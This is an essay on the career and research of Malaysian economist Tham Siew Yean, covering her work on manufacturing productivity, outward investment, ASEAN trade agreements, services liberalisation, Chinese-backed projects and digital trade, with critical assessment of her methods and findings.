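# Tham Siew Yean: The Career and Work of a Malaysian Trade Economist

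## Her training, posts and the economy she set out to study

Tham Siew Yean is a Malaysian economist who works on international trade, foreign direct investment and industrial policy, chiefly in Malaysia and its neighbours in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Foreign direct investment (FDI) gives a company lasting control or influence over a business in another country, such as a factory it builds there. Industrial policy is government action to develop chosen industries or capabilities. She mainly studies what Malaysia gains from the foreign companies that invest in it, and in recent years she has also written a good deal on Chinese investment, digital trade and American tariffs. She is Professor Emeritus at Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia (UKM), the country's national university, and a Visiting Senior Fellow at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore.

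### From Rochester to UKM

Tham took her PhD in economics at the University of Rochester in the United States. The literature catalogue EconBiz lists two early papers of hers on the theory of tariffs, from 1988 and 1989. The later one is about a market with only two sellers. Unlike sellers in a market with many small competitors, each of the two can influence the price, and each sets its price or output with the other in mind. A tariff on the foreign seller therefore changes how both behave, so its effect on prices can't be worked out from its size alone. By 1997 Tham had turned to Malaysian evidence, with a paper on productivity growth in the country's manufacturing.

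At UKM, she was based at the Institute of Malaysian and International Studies, known as IKMAS from its Malay name. The institute dates from 1 April 1995 and draws on the social sciences and humanities. According to IKMAS's *Message from Director* (2015), it grew into a centre for graduate study and policy research. It also ran externally funded fellowship programmes, including one that Japan's Nippon Foundation sponsored for Asian public intellectuals, and from 1996 it hosted a visiting chair in international studies.

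In August 2013 UKM merged the institute's work with that of two sister units and divided regional studies among four centres. At the start of 2015 the whole institute had only 12 full-time research fellows, two adjunct professors, one postdoctoral fellow and four junior fellows.

Tham was Professor of International Trade at IKMAS and also served as its director. Her term as director appears to have come before that of Professor Nathan, who took over the post on 1 January 2011, according to the Asia-Europe Institute at the University of Malaya. By 2017 she had left both posts but remained an adjunct at IKMAS, according to *AEC2017*, a University of Malaya conference biography. By 2023 she was Professor Emeritus.

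### ISEAS

The same 2017 biography lists her as a Senior Fellow at ISEAS, whose initials come from its older name, the Institute of Southeast Asian Studies. The institute still studies only that region, and its researchers write about its politics, societies and economies for officials and the public as well as scholars. UBC Press' *Tham Siew Yean* also calls her a senior fellow and lists two ISEAS titles from these years. She edited a 2017 book on foreign investment in logistics with Sanchita Basu Das, and wrote a 2019 study of a digital free trade zone with Andrew Kam Jia Yi, a UKM economist and regular co-author.

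Her title had changed to Visiting Senior Fellow by 26 October 2021, when ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute (2021) published an interview with her. A University of Malaya profile updated in April 2023 gives the same title, which she still holds. According to Khazanah Research Institute's *Professor Emeritus Dr. Tham Siew Yean*, her fellowship for 2025 to 2027 is in Regional Economic Studies, the ISEAS programme for the economies of the region as a whole.

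ISEAS also has a Malaysia Studies Programme, which covers subjects close to hers. The institute describes it as a programme on Malaysian politics, society and business, with projects that have included Chinese-backed ports and railways and the long-run shift in the economy's structure. In 2023 the two programmes jointly held a webinar on the New Industrial Master Plan 2030 (NIMP 2030), the Malaysian government's plan for manufacturing from 2023 to 2030. Tham spoke alongside VGR Chandran, a professor of industrial development, and Lee Heng Guie, who heads a research centre belonging to Malaysia's Chinese chambers of commerce. ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute's announcement, *Malaysia's New Industrial Master Plan 2030*, gives her title but does not assign her to either programme.

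### Advising, boards and public writing

Alongside these posts she has worked as a consultant for clients including Malaysia's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the two banks' institutes, and ERIA, a research body that serves ASEAN and East Asian governments. Khazanah Research Institute says she has also taken part in policy-making for some of Malaysia's national plans. She therefore knows first-hand how Malaysian trade and industrial policy is made, but when she assesses it, she is also judging the work of a ministry she has advised.

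She used to sit on the board of the Global Development Network, an international organisation that supports social science research in developing countries. She is a board member of the Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia, a policy think tank in Kuala Lumpur. On 19 November 2024 she became a trustee of Khazanah Research Institute, another Malaysian policy institute, which studies subjects including wages, housing, trade and industrial development. She also serves on the editorial boards of several journals in Malaysia and abroad.

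The other half of her output is public commentary. According to her profile at the Khazanah institute, she writes commentaries on the same subjects as her journal articles because access to the articles is restricted. Readers without a university library, including most factory owners and a fair number of civil servants, would otherwise have to pay for each article or do without. Much of this writing appears on Fulcrum, the commentary site that ISEAS runs. Fulcrum's *Tham Siew Yean* lists 40 pieces, and the recent ones cover American tariff threats, forced labour in imported goods and the movement of skilled workers within ASEAN. A commentary has little room for data or method, so a reader who wants to check an argument often has to go back to the longer studies.

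### Foreign factories and the gains that stay

Her first papers on tariffs came out as Malaysia was recovering from the severe recession of 1985–86. Growth had been strong in the 1970s, partly through luck. According to *Malaysian labor markets under structural adjustment*, the country, an oil exporter, had windfalls from two jumps in the oil price and a commodity boom. These prices fell in the 1980s, and the recession followed. Growth resumed in 1987, sooner than some observers had expected.

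Manufacturing for export offered Malaysia a way to grow that depended less on the price of oil. Since the early 1970s foreign companies, many of them electronics makers, had been setting up plants there that imported parts, assembled them and exported the product. More companies came in the years after the recession, and manufactured goods grew to make up most of the country's exports. The plants brought jobs and foreign currency, but it is harder to say how much else they brought, because a country can earn much less from an export than the export is worth.

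In an invented example, a foreign-owned plant in Malaysia exports a device for US$100, and the trade figures record the full US$100. But the plant has bought US$60 of parts from abroad, so the work done in Malaysia adds only US$40. That US$40 covers wages, payments to local suppliers, taxes and the owner's profit, and the profit may leave the country as well. If the plant then doubles its exports to US$200 while its imported parts rise to US$160, the work done in Malaysia still adds only US$40.

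The device is part of a global value chain, in which companies split the production of one good or service into stages across several countries, each adding part of the value. One country may supply the design, another the chips, and Malaysia the assembly and testing. Some stages pay better than others. When economists say a country is "moving up" the chain, they mean that its firms and workers are taking on stages that add more value, such as design or making difficult components. Tham has written about this with Kam and Nor Izzatina Aziz in a study of ASEAN's trade with China in information and communications technology.

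Another way to keep more of the US$100 at home is through domestic linkages, the purchases and sales between foreign-owned firms and local ones. If the plant replaces US$10 of imported parts with parts from a Malaysian supplier that uses no imported inputs, the value added at home rises from US$40 to US$50 with no increase in exports. If the supplier spends US$4 of its US$10 on imported metal, the gain is only US$6.

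Spillovers are gains in skill, technology or productivity that local firms and workers pick up from foreign firms without paying their full price. They are less visible because they don't show up in the US$100. For example, the plant's engineers might show the supplier how to cut its rate of faulty parts, which improves the supplier's work for all its customers. Or a technician might leave after ten years and start a company.

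Spillovers are also hard to prove. If local firms near foreign plants are more productive, they may have learned from the foreigners, or the foreigners may have chosen to build where local firms were already good. A foreign plant that pays well can also harm nearby firms by hiring away their best staff. Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia's *Prof. Dr. Andrew Kam Jia Yi* lists among Kam's publications a 2016 study of Malaysian manufacturing with the question "Death of linkages in host countries?" in its title.

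Malaysia's government was also still seeking stronger domestic linkages more than three decades after the recovery. It made them one of the six goals of NIMP 2030, which it launched on 1 September 2023.

A low domestic share is not necessarily a failure. If a government ordered the plant to buy most of its parts locally, the share might rise from 40 to 80 per cent. But if the local parts cost more or worked less well and exports fell from US$100 to US$30, the country would add US$24 instead of US$40. An economist therefore has to look beyond the share and find out whether local firms can supply what the foreign plants need at a price they will pay, and what would help them do so.

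## Research at UKM on investment, productivity and trade

### Productivity in the boom of 1986–90

Malaysian factory output grew very fast after the recession of the mid-1980s, and economists disagreed over whether factories had also become more efficient. Output can rise because factories use more machines, workers and materials, or because they get more out of the ones they have. Tham, then in UKM's Faculty of Economics, tried to measure these efficiency gains with Choong Pee-Yin of Institut Teknologi MARA.

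They used growth accounting. In a hypothetical example, output grows 10 per cent in a year while capital grows 12 per cent and labour 5 per cent. If 0.4 of the income from production goes to capital and 0.6 to labour, then capital accounts for 4.8 percentage points of the growth (12 × 0.4) and labour for 3.0 (5 × 0.6). The remaining 2.2 points are what economists call the growth of total factor productivity (TFP).

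Nobody observes the 2.2 figure for productivity growth directly, so any error in the other numbers affects it. If the statisticians missed some new machines and capital actually grew 15 per cent, capital's contribution rises to 6.0 and productivity growth falls to 1.0. Idle machines cause the opposite error. When a factory installs equipment it doesn't yet need, its capital rises but its output doesn't, so its productivity seems to fall.

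Choong and Tham (1995), in *Total Factor Productivity in the Malaysian Manufacturing Sector*, added a third input, the materials and energy that factories buy. Their formula was

TFP growth = q − (s₁ × m) − (s₂ × k) − (s₃ × l)

where q, m, k and l are the growth rates of output, materials, capital and labour, and each s is that input's share of the value of output. The formula assumes that each input earns what it adds to production and that doubling every input doubles output. The data came from official surveys of 61 industries for 1986–90. To get both large and small industries, the two economists ranked those in each branch of manufacturing by output and took every third one.

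Output grew by an average of 13.7 per cent a year and total factor productivity by only 0.64 per cent, so productivity accounted for 4.67 per cent of output growth. Materials and energy accounted for 66.5 per cent, capital for 22.8 per cent and labour for 6.1 per cent.

The result depends heavily on 1990, when capital grew by 33 per cent, about twice as fast as output, and TFP fell by 3.9 per cent. Without that year, productivity's contribution nearly triples, to 13.6 per cent. Choong and Tham thought that companies had bought machines ahead of demand and weren't yet using them fully. They pointed out that TFP fell in 29 of the 61 industries, and that capital had grown faster than output in 23 of those. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because fast capital growth arithmetically lowers measured TFP whether or not machines stand idle.

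Some of the industry figures are hard to believe. Estimated TFP in biscuit factories grew by 40.6 per cent a year, mainly because their recorded capital shrank by 66 per cent a year, which probably reflects a fault in the asset records. The capital figures left out land and buildings, and the labour figures counted workers instead of hours. Choong and Tham warned that the TFP estimates were sensitive to how they measured the inputs.

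Other estimates for Malaysia were similarly low or lower. An earlier Malaysian study, which used broader industry groups and didn't correct for inflation, found falling productivity in every group over 1973–89. Tham's follow-up papers of 1996 and 1997 put TFP growth in manufacturing at 0.3 per cent a year for 1986–91. Noorasiah and Zakariah's *Decomposition of TFP Growth* (2009), which used a different method and data for 1983–2000, found that technical change contributed little. Choong and Tham cite a much better result for Singapore, where a similar measure showed that productivity accounted for an estimated third of manufacturing growth in 1986–90.

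They recommended more training, run partly by industry associations with tax support, so that factories would have the skilled workers to use their new machines. They also wanted stronger links between factories and local suppliers, and more encouragement for domestic investment alongside foreign investment. They based the advice on suppliers partly on the large contribution of materials to output growth, but that result is weak evidence for it. Materials made up about two-thirds of the value of output and grew at the same rate as output, so they would account for about two-thirds of the growth in any factory that simply got bigger. The paper's import figures support the advice better, since imported materials could make up 70 per cent of input costs in electronics and electrical machinery.

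### Malaysian companies abroad

By 2007 Tham was director of IKMAS and was studying Malaysian companies' investment abroad. Economists had written very little about this, though they had written a great deal about foreign companies in Malaysia. According to the central bank, investment abroad had risen from 1.1 billion ringgit in 1991 to 142 billion in 2006. But Tham (2007) showed in *Outward Foreign Direct Investment from Malaysia* that about 86 per cent of the 2006 total went to Labuan, a Malaysian island that serves as an offshore financial centre. The central bank recorded only the first destination, so nobody could tell where the money ended up. Much of it was loans between related companies. Purchases of ownership stakes came to 7.6 billion ringgit, less than in 1998.

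The statistics didn't show why companies went abroad, so Tham interviewed executives at seven companies in October and November 2005. She used a framework from the economist John Dunning to organise their answers by what advantage a company owns, why it produces in a particular country, and why it runs the foreign operation itself rather than, for example, licensing a local firm.

The two manufacturers, a candle maker and a company called Furniweb, had gone to Vietnam for cheaper labour and exported from there. The five service companies mostly wanted new customers. One was the international arm of Telekom Malaysia, the state-controlled telephone company. It had invested in Africa in the 1990s in line with the government's wish for more business with developing countries. After a change of government in Ghana, the new administration declined to renew the company's deal, and the company lost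 control of its venture there. It later turned to Asian markets that it chose on commercial grounds.

Malaysia's government offered tax breaks, loans, trade missions and advice. The telephone company thought its industry was entirely market-driven. The other firms named only one policy that had helped, the tax exemption on foreign income they brought home. None of the six knew of a newer incentive for buying foreign companies. Furniweb had consulted the Malaysian embassy and the national trade agency, but it learned how to set up a factory from Japanese and Taiwanese investors in Vietnam. Several companies wanted help finding reliable local partners.

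Tham warned that the sample of seven companies was small and not random. A business association had suggested some of them because it thought they would agree to talk, and she found the rest through her own contacts. All seven had already invested abroad, so the interviews can't show whether the tax exemption changed anyone's decision. That would require a comparison with similar companies that had not invested abroad.

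*Re-examining the determinants of Malaysia's outward FDI* (Teo, Tham and Kam, 2015), which she wrote later with two UKM colleagues, used statistics instead. It covered the 15 main destinations over 2003–11, by which time Malaysia was sending out more capital than it received. It found that market size, tax rates, openness, distance and cultural closeness all affected this investment, most of which was probably made to reach customers. *The Determinants of Outward Foreign Direct Investment From ASEAN* (Ibrahim, 2017) reached the same conclusion about the motives of investors from Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in 2001–12. The companies with the two factories in Vietnam did go there for cheap labour, but they don't seem to have been typical.

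### Higher education as an export

Another of the seven companies, INTI College, ran centres in China where students took a foundation year before moving to Malaysia. In 2004 it had about 1,000 Chinese students on its Malaysian campuses. Their fees count as Malaysian exports, even though the teaching takes place in Malaysia, because they are part of trade in services, which covers cross-border sales of services such as transport, education and finance. Education can be traded through online courses, students who travel abroad, foreign branches of universities and lecturers who teach abroad. INTI's Chinese centres were foreign investments that brought export customers to Malaysia. Tham and Kam asked in *Trade and Investment Linkages in Higher Education Services in Malaysia* whether the government coordinated its trade and investment policies.

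Private colleges served local students before they became an export industry. According to *Domestic regulations in Malaysia's higher education sector*, public universities had too few places and applied ethnic quotas after 1970, and the government let private colleges expand partly to reduce ethnic tension over access. It later hoped they would also reduce the country's services trade deficit by keeping more Malaysian students at home.

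In *Assessing policies for attracting international students*, Tham and Alavi put Malaysia's share of the world market for international students at 2 per cent. They compared how the country's own policies and its global, regional and bilateral trade agreements affected the factors that draw students to Malaysia, and credited the domestic policies with attracting students.

Malaysia has since become a net receiver of students. The World Bank, in *Deep-Dive on Malaysia's Higher Education Services Trade* (2022), attributes this to affordable programmes of assured quality and to the branch campuses of foreign universities, but calls the accreditation process cumbersome. Growth has been slower than the government planned. The PIE News' *Challenges and Opportunities* gives the official target as 250,000 international students by 2025. Seb Murray, in *QS Insights Magazine*, gives the same target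 but dates it to 2030, and reports concern about uneven standards and graduates whose skills don't match the jobs available.

### Free trade agreements with India and China

In 2014 Tham and Kam published two studies of how ASEAN's trade agreements had affected its exports of manufactured goods. Both used a gravity model, which predicts that two countries will trade more if their economies are large and they are close together. Economists can then add tariffs to the model to see whether they explain any of the remaining differences in trade.

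Tham and Kam (2014), in *Reassessing the Impact of the ASEAN-India Free Trade Agreement*, applied the model to India's trade with Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand over 2000–2010. An ASEAN country's exports to India were about 1.5 per cent higher when its economy was 1 per cent larger, and almost 3 per cent lower when the country was 1 per cent farther from India. ASEAN exports to India were also higher when Indian tariffs were lower, but lower ASEAN tariffs had no statistically significant effect on India's exports.

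The difference is consistent with the tariff cuts each side made. India had more to cut, and between 2009 and 2010 the proportion of its product categories with tariffs of 5 per cent or less rose from 11.4 to 41.8 per cent, while ASEAN's rose from 49.9 to 55.3 per cent. The agreement on goods took effect in January 2010, so the study covers only the first year of cuts. Tham and Kam noted that a longer period might give different results.

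Tham and Kam mainly concluded that tariffs mattered less than trade costs, such as freight charges and customs delays. They wanted the agreement to include specific measures to speed up trade, with targets that could be monitored. Their regression gives the conclusion only limited support, because it uses distance to stand for trade costs, and distance doesn't change when a port becomes more efficient. The estimated effect of distance comes from comparing five countries at different distances from India. The effect of tariffs also looks small partly because of the units. Tham and Kam describe a tariff index that equals 100 in 2007, and on that scale their estimate implies that halving India's tariffs would raise ASEAN's exports by about 15 per cent.

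Trade in electronic parts is better evidence that low tariffs aren't enough. ASEAN and India had both joined a World Trade Organization agreement that removes tariffs on information technology goods. Yet parts for these goods fell from 24.5 per cent of ASEAN's manufactured exports to India in 2000 to 10.8 per cent in 2013. Multinational companies had built their Asian supply networks mostly without India.

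China was at the centre of those networks. Most statistical studies found that the ASEAN–China trade agreement had raised ASEAN's exports, but surveys found that few companies used the lower tariffs in such agreements. In *Re-examining the Impact of ACFTA on ASEAN's Exports of Manufactured Goods* (2014), Tham and Kam suggested that a tariff cut may make no difference to trade in parts, because multinationals decide where parts go and host governments often let them import parts duty-free into export zones. They therefore ran separate gravity models for parts and finished goods, and found that the agreement affected the two kinds of export differently.

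Other economists who accounted for trade in parts viewed the agreement more favourably. *The impact of the ACFTA on ASEAN-PRC trade* also extends the gravity model to cover components, and finds a substantially larger increase in trade than a conventional model predicts. Both results could be right, because that study looks at trade in both directions, while Tham and Kam looked only at ASEAN's exports of manufactured goods.

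### Better parts or more exports

In *Moving Up the Value Chain in ICT*, Tham, Kam and Abdul Aziz looked for changes in the quality of the information and communications technology parts that four major ASEAN economies sold to China. They examined quality because exports to China could have grown while ASEAN's factories went on doing the same work.

Trade records give only indirect evidence of quality. If a country sells a million chips for US$2 million one year and a million for US$3 million a few years later, the average price has risen from US$2 to US$3. The chips may be better, but there may also have been a shortage, or the factory may be doing the same work and paying US$1 more per chip for imported materials. Economists therefore compare prices with those of competitors and check whether buyers stay when the price rises.

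Tham and colleagues found little or no improvement in quality after 2005 in trade category 776, the most important group of parts, which includes semiconductors. Quality rose more clearly in category 772, which includes switches and circuit boards, but those goods made up a small share of exports. Total exports of ICT goods to China kept growing despite the lack of progress in semiconductors, because companies moved into products other than parts.

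Gangnes and Van Assche (2010), in *Global Production Networks in Electronics and Intra-Asian Trade*, were somewhat more positive. They used production as well as trade data and found that electronics in ASEAN was becoming more sophisticated, though less so than in Asia's newly industrialised economies. The findings are compatible, because a country's electronics industry can advance while the parts it sells to China stay much the same.

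Export totals also include the value of imported materials. *Processing Trade Activities in Malaysia* (2016) separates factories that process imported inputs for export from other manufacturers, and finds that only 39.6 per cent of the value of these factories' exports was added in Malaysia. Tham and Kam addressed the same problem in *Trade in value added* (2017), a chapter on Malaysia that uses input-output analysis, which traces what each industry buys from the others.

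Later research gives little sign that Malaysia caught up. *Measuring Structural Power in Global Value Chains* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used data for 1995–2018 to build an index of Malaysia's power in these chains based on value added, and found that this power had declined. *Global Supply Chains and Technology Upgrading in the ASEAN-China Relationship* (Chew, Gulam Hassan and Ruiz Estrada, 2020) observed that China was capturing more of the value as its technology improved. But China's costs were also rising, and *East Asia-Pacific's Participation in the Global Value Chain for Electronic Products* (Torsekar and VerWey) described this as an opportunity for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam to take on more of the work.

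## Services, Chinese projects and digital trade at ISEAS

### Logistics firms and ASEAN's promises

A factory that exports needs trucks, warehouses, ports and customs agents, and it can lose orders if these are slow or expensive. By one estimate, logistics costs came to 8 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in Singapore, 13 per cent in Malaysia, 20 per cent in Thailand and 27 per cent in Indonesia. Foreign logistics companies might bring these costs down, and ASEAN governments had agreed to let them in. In *Services Liberalization in ASEAN*, Tham and Basu Das (2018) compared what the ten countries then in ASEAN had promised with the rules they applied. Tham wrote the chapters on Malaysia and Brunei.

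ASEAN members signed the ASEAN Framework Agreement on Services (AFAS) in 1995. They later agreed that by 2008 foreigners should be able to own at least 49 per cent of a logistics company. That minimum was to rise to 51 per cent two years later and reach 70 per cent by 2013. Across services as a whole, only Singapore met the ownership targets. The Philippine constitution caps foreign ownership of public utilities, which include parts of logistics, at 40 per cent. Thailand's Foreign Business Act was also restrictive, but foreign companies avoided its limits by using Thai nominees as partners.

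The book includes ASEAN Secretariat and World Bank scores for services in general, on a scale from 0 (completely open) to 100 (completely closed). Brunei has no score for its actual rules.

| Country | AFAS commitments | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| Indonesia | 49.5 | 48.3 |
| Laos | 55.3 | 44.6 |
| Malaysia | 54.2 | 42.3 |
| Myanmar | 42.8 | 26.4 |
| Philippines | 55.0 | 48.6 |
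| Singapore | 30.5 | 10.8 |
| Thailand | 58.5 | 43.8 |
| Vietnam | 36.4 | 36.0 |

All nine countries were more open in practice than they had promised to be. Malaysia could therefore have tightened its rules, moving its score from 42.3 to 50, without breaking its commitments. That is a risk for a company building a warehouse to last twenty years.

Foreign firms could also face obstacles that AFAS didn't cover. For example, a Singaporean company allowed to own 70 per cent of a trucking business in a neighbouring country might still need a licence from one ministry, approval from another and work permits for its managers. In several countries, officials decided such matters case by case. Tham found that foreign investment in Malaysia's logistics industry was small but growing. She thought the country's commitments were unlikely to have caused the growth, because they were limited and firms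 still needed licences in the regulated parts of the industry. Malaysia had adopted international good practice for reviewing its regulations, but she argued that this wouldn't lower costs until the government changed the regulations.

Small local logistics firms often opposed further opening because they feared the competition. Most of the chapters recommend helping them grow. Ruth Banomyong, who wrote the chapter on Thailand, thought the government should put users of logistics first, because exporters and manufacturers need cheap transport and the country gains little from protecting local providers.

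The book describes barriers better than it measures their cost. ASEAN had no common definition of logistics, and the standard international classification of industries has no category for it, so most of the chapters use figures for transport and storage, which for some countries include communications.

Tham returned to the problem in 2026, in Fulcrum's *ASEAN Services Liberalisation*. By then members had made ten rounds of AFAS commitments, covering 111 to 122 of 128 services subsectors, depending on the country. But only about 14 per cent of their services trade was with one another, compared with 21 per cent of their goods trade. She concluded that little had changed since a 2015 report by the World Bank and ASEAN, which attributed much of the weakness in regional services trade to regulatory and technical barriers.

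The trade shares are weak evidence on their own. ASEAN countries may buy many of their services from richer economies and sell many to tourists from China. Trade statistics also usually leave out most sales by foreign-owned branches, which Tham and Basu Das described as the most important form of services trade. Services attracted more than 67 per cent of foreign direct investment into ASEAN in 2024, so the barriers don't keep out all foreign investors.

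A newer treaty, the ASEAN Trade in Services Agreement (ATISA), came into force in 2021 and reverses how governments make commitments. Under AFAS, a government opened only the sectors it listed, whereas under ATISA it opens everything except what it lists. A country that limits foreign ownership of warehouses to 49 per cent could therefore leave warehouses off its AFAS list without disclosing the limit, but under ATISA it must declare the limit or give it up. Tham welcomed the greater transparency but warned that a country with many restrictions could declare them all and keep them. Most members have five years to draw up their lists, Vietnam has seven, and Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar have 13, until 2034.

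In 2025 ASEAN added a voluntary framework for reforming domestic regulations, which she considers the most persistent barriers. She wants the country chairing ASEAN in 2027 to review how the framework is used and press for more reform. She doesn't explain what would persuade a reluctant government to agree.

The economists Roy and Sauve assess ASEAN more favourably in *More (or Less) than Meets the Eye?*, describing its efforts to integrate services as arguably more extensive and substantive than those of any other regional group involving developing countries. Both assessments can be right, because Roy and Sauve compare ASEAN with other regions, while Tham compares it with its own goal of a free flow of services.

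### A railway and a port

The East Coast Rail Link is a 665-kilometre electric railway that a Chinese state-owned company is building across Peninsular Malaysia. It will connect Port Klang on the west coast with Kuantan Port and Kota Bharu on the east coast. *Malaysia Cuts ECRL Costs, but Can the Mega Railway Project Pay?* (Tham, 2023) examines the railway's commercial prospects after the government reduced the project's cost. The Malaysian company that owns the line expects 70 per cent of its revenue to come from freight, so those prospects depend largely on whether businesses will move their goods from road to rail.

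In her 2024 Fulcrum commentary, *The East Coast Rail Link (ECRL)'s Green Proposition*, Tham had doubts about whether the railway would win freight from trucks. Trucks carried an estimated 97.5 per cent of Malaysia's freight in 2017. The roads were good, private hauliers were flexible, and the government capped the price of diesel for goods vehicles at RM2.15 a litre. The railway's promoters hoped that its lower carbon emissions would attract customers. But large listed companies already had to report their emissions, and they could turn to cleaner trucks before the first trains ran. One haulier, Swift Haulage, had added electric Volvos to its fleet in 2023.

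She expected the railway to attract mainly smaller companies, whose cargo it would have to combine into full loads at collection points along the line. She recommended working with logistics companies to do this and gradually removing the diesel subsidy for trucks, which would make rail more competitive. She may have overestimated the threat from electric trucks. They cost about RM2 million each, so hauliers are unlikely to replace much of their diesel fleet quickly, and large companies may still be looking for cleaner transport when the railway opens.

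Tham also questioned the choice of electricity supplier. The consortium that won the contract planned to use 30 per cent renewable energy, while the national utility aimed for renewables to make up 40 per cent of its capacity by 2025. She suggested that the utility was the greener choice on paper, but the two figures may not be comparable. Capacity is the most that power stations can produce, and solar farms produce nothing at night, so a utility with 40 per cent renewable capacity could easily get less than 30 per cent of its electricity from renewables.

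When Tham wrote, the line's owner planned to finish construction by the end of 2026 and start services in January 2027. In December 2025, *Malaysia's ECRL Project*, published by UMPSA, a university in Pahang, still gave 2027 for full operations. On that schedule, the line will have no freight revenue in 2026, so her doubts cannot be checked against revenue that year. The article also warns of lasting damage to the soil along the route, which Tham's comparison of emissions does not cover.

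Melaka Gateway has achieved much less, despite much grander plans. The developer, KAJ Development, launched it in 2014 as a RM40 billion complex on four islands, three of them reclaimed, with a deep-water port, a container terminal, an industrial park and a cruise terminal. It was supposed to create 45,000 jobs. According to BRI Monitor's *Melaka Gateway*, the developer signed an agreement with three Chinese state-owned companies in 2017 to invest in three of the islands.

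In *The Return of Melaka Gateway*, published in Fulcrum in February 2024, Tham explained how far the project had been scaled back. The federal government had revoked the port's operating licence in 2018 for lack of progress and restored it in 2020 after a legal battle. Also in 2020, the state government ended the land reclamation agreement because the developer had missed its deadlines. The two sides reportedly settled in 2023, and the developer revived the project as a RM682 million cruise terminal, worth less than 2 per cent of the original value. Malaysians owned all the developer's shares by June 2022, and China's involvement had shrunk to land reclamation by Sinohydro, a state-owned contractor.

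Although the project was far smaller, the developer hoped for seven million tourists a year, compared with 2.5 million in the original plan. Tham pointed out that Penang, a larger heritage city with a recently upgraded cruise terminal, received only half a million international cruise tourists in 2023. Seven million a year would mean about 19,000 visitors a day. She asked what they would do in Melaka, and whether a small city could absorb them without damaging the historic centre they came to see.

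The developer expected to complete the terminal by 2026, but the terminal's current status is unclear. In October 2024, the project tracker Future Southeast Asia still linked to a video about whether the revival could succeed.

In both commentaries, Tham focuses more on the customers than on the Chinese companies. She asks who will use each project, what alternatives they have and what else must change before they use it. These are sensible questions for any large project, but they leave out much of the public cost. She does not estimate in either commentary what taxpayers would lose if the customers stayed away.

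### The Digital Free Trade Zone

Malaysia launched its Digital Free Trade Zone in November 2017 in partnership with Jack Ma, executive chairman of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. An ordinary free trade zone lets companies import goods duty-free to process or re-export them. This one was meant to help small and medium-sized Malaysian firms sell abroad online. According to HSBC's *About Digital Free Trade Zone*, the goals for 2025 included US$38 billion in exports by these firms and more than 60,000 jobs.

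In *The Digital Free Trade Zone (DFTZ)* (2018), Tham described how the zone was supposed to work. A small firm would list its products on a platform such as Alibaba or Lazada, and a centre near Kuala Lumpur's airport would help process and deliver its orders. Faster procedures had already cut cargo clearance at one terminal from six hours to three. Approved firms could get RM5,000 in government support, half for joining a platform and half for other e-commerce costs. Malaysia's postal company was converting a former airport terminal for the first phase at a cost of RM60 million. Alibaba's logistics company planned to invest with Malaysia Airports in a larger site, due to open in 2020. Tham also mentioned a reported plan by Alibaba's cloud business for a data centre in Malaysia, but she didn't assess it.

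About 2,072 firms had joined the zone's platforms, but she doubted that joining would do much for their exports. According to census figures, 43,460 small and medium-sized firms used e-commerce, but only 5.9 per cent of their e-commerce income came from international transactions. Some firms seemed to have joined Alibaba for the prestige and then waited for buyers to find them. Successful exporters studied their competitors' prices, changed their products and looked for customers. They also had to meet the importing country's standards. A Malaysian food producer, for example, might need a certified factory before it could sell abroad, and faster customs clearance in Kuala Lumpur would not remove that requirement.

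The zone also made importing easier. The government raised the limit for tax-free online purchases there from RM500 to RM800, while China's limit was only about US$8. Tham warned that cheap Chinese consumer goods could put some Malaysian producers and retailers out of business. Her comparison of the limits supports the point about unequal treatment, but it can't show how many extra imports the higher limit would bring, since some of those goods would have come anyway.

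A year later Tham and Kam (2019), in *Exploring the Trade Potential of the DFTZ for Malaysian SMEs*, looked at the results published by then. More firms were joining, and the government was reporting the value of their exports. But the figures didn't separate new exporters from existing ones, or Malaysian products from re-exports. If a company that already sold US$1 million of snacks abroad moved those sales to the zone, the government could report US$1 million of exports through the zone even though Malaysia's total exports hadn't grown. Re-exports could also raise the zone's total, although most of their value comes from abroad. The published figures didn't include imports through the zone.

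Tham and Kam were more positive about imports than Tham had been in 2018, noting that imports could make small firms more competitive, give consumers more choice and supply the re-export trade. They also found that Malaysia was losing its comparative advantage in exports to China and using more imported inputs to produce them. These trends affect how much the zone can achieve, but they occurred across Malaysia's trade as a whole and don't show whether the zone improved or worsened them.

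The Penang Institute, a Malaysian think tank, expected the zone to increase trade substantially. It also noted that details were scarce and nobody had thoroughly assessed the effects.

### Targets without baselines

On 19 February 2021 the government published its Digital Economy Blueprint for 2021 to 2030, with 22 strategies and 76 national and sectoral initiatives. Tham thought a shorter plan would have been better. In Fulcrum's *Malaysia's Digital Economy Blueprint*, she criticised it for setting targets without giving starting figures. For example, the government wanted the digital economy to contribute 22.6 per cent of GDP by 2025, but readers couldn't tell whether that was ambitious because the plan didn't give the current share. An earlier e-commerce plan had given a 2015 figure next to each target for 2020.

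The official statistics support her. Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Digital Economy* lists a release from October 2019 that put the share at 18.5 per cent, so the planners had a figure they could have used. The later series, in Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Information and Communication Technology Satellite Account 2024* (2025), covers information and communications technology and e-commerce:

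| Year | Share of GDP (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 19.2 |
| 2020 | 22.6 |
| 2021 | 23.2 |
| 2022 | 23.1 |
| 2023 | 23.5 |
| 2024 | 23.4 |

Malaysia had therefore reached its 2025 target in 2020, before the government announced the target. The planners probably didn't know this, because annual statistics come out well after the year ends. The pandemic had also inflated the digital economy's share of GDP. Digital output rose by 10.4 per cent in 2020 while the whole economy shrank. If GDP had stayed at its 2019 level, the share would have risen only to about 21.2 per cent, so around 1.4 points of the 3.4-point increase came from the fall in GDP.

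The Star's *12MP* (2021) reported in September 2021 that the government's new five-year plan had raised the target to 25.5 per cent by 2025. Yet in May 2022 a minister still expected a share of 22.6 per cent in 2025, according to The Star's *Malaysia's digital economy to contribute 22.6% to GDP* (2022). The higher target looks out of reach, because the share rose by only 0.8 points between 2020 and 2024 and would have had to rise by another 2.1 points in 2025 alone.

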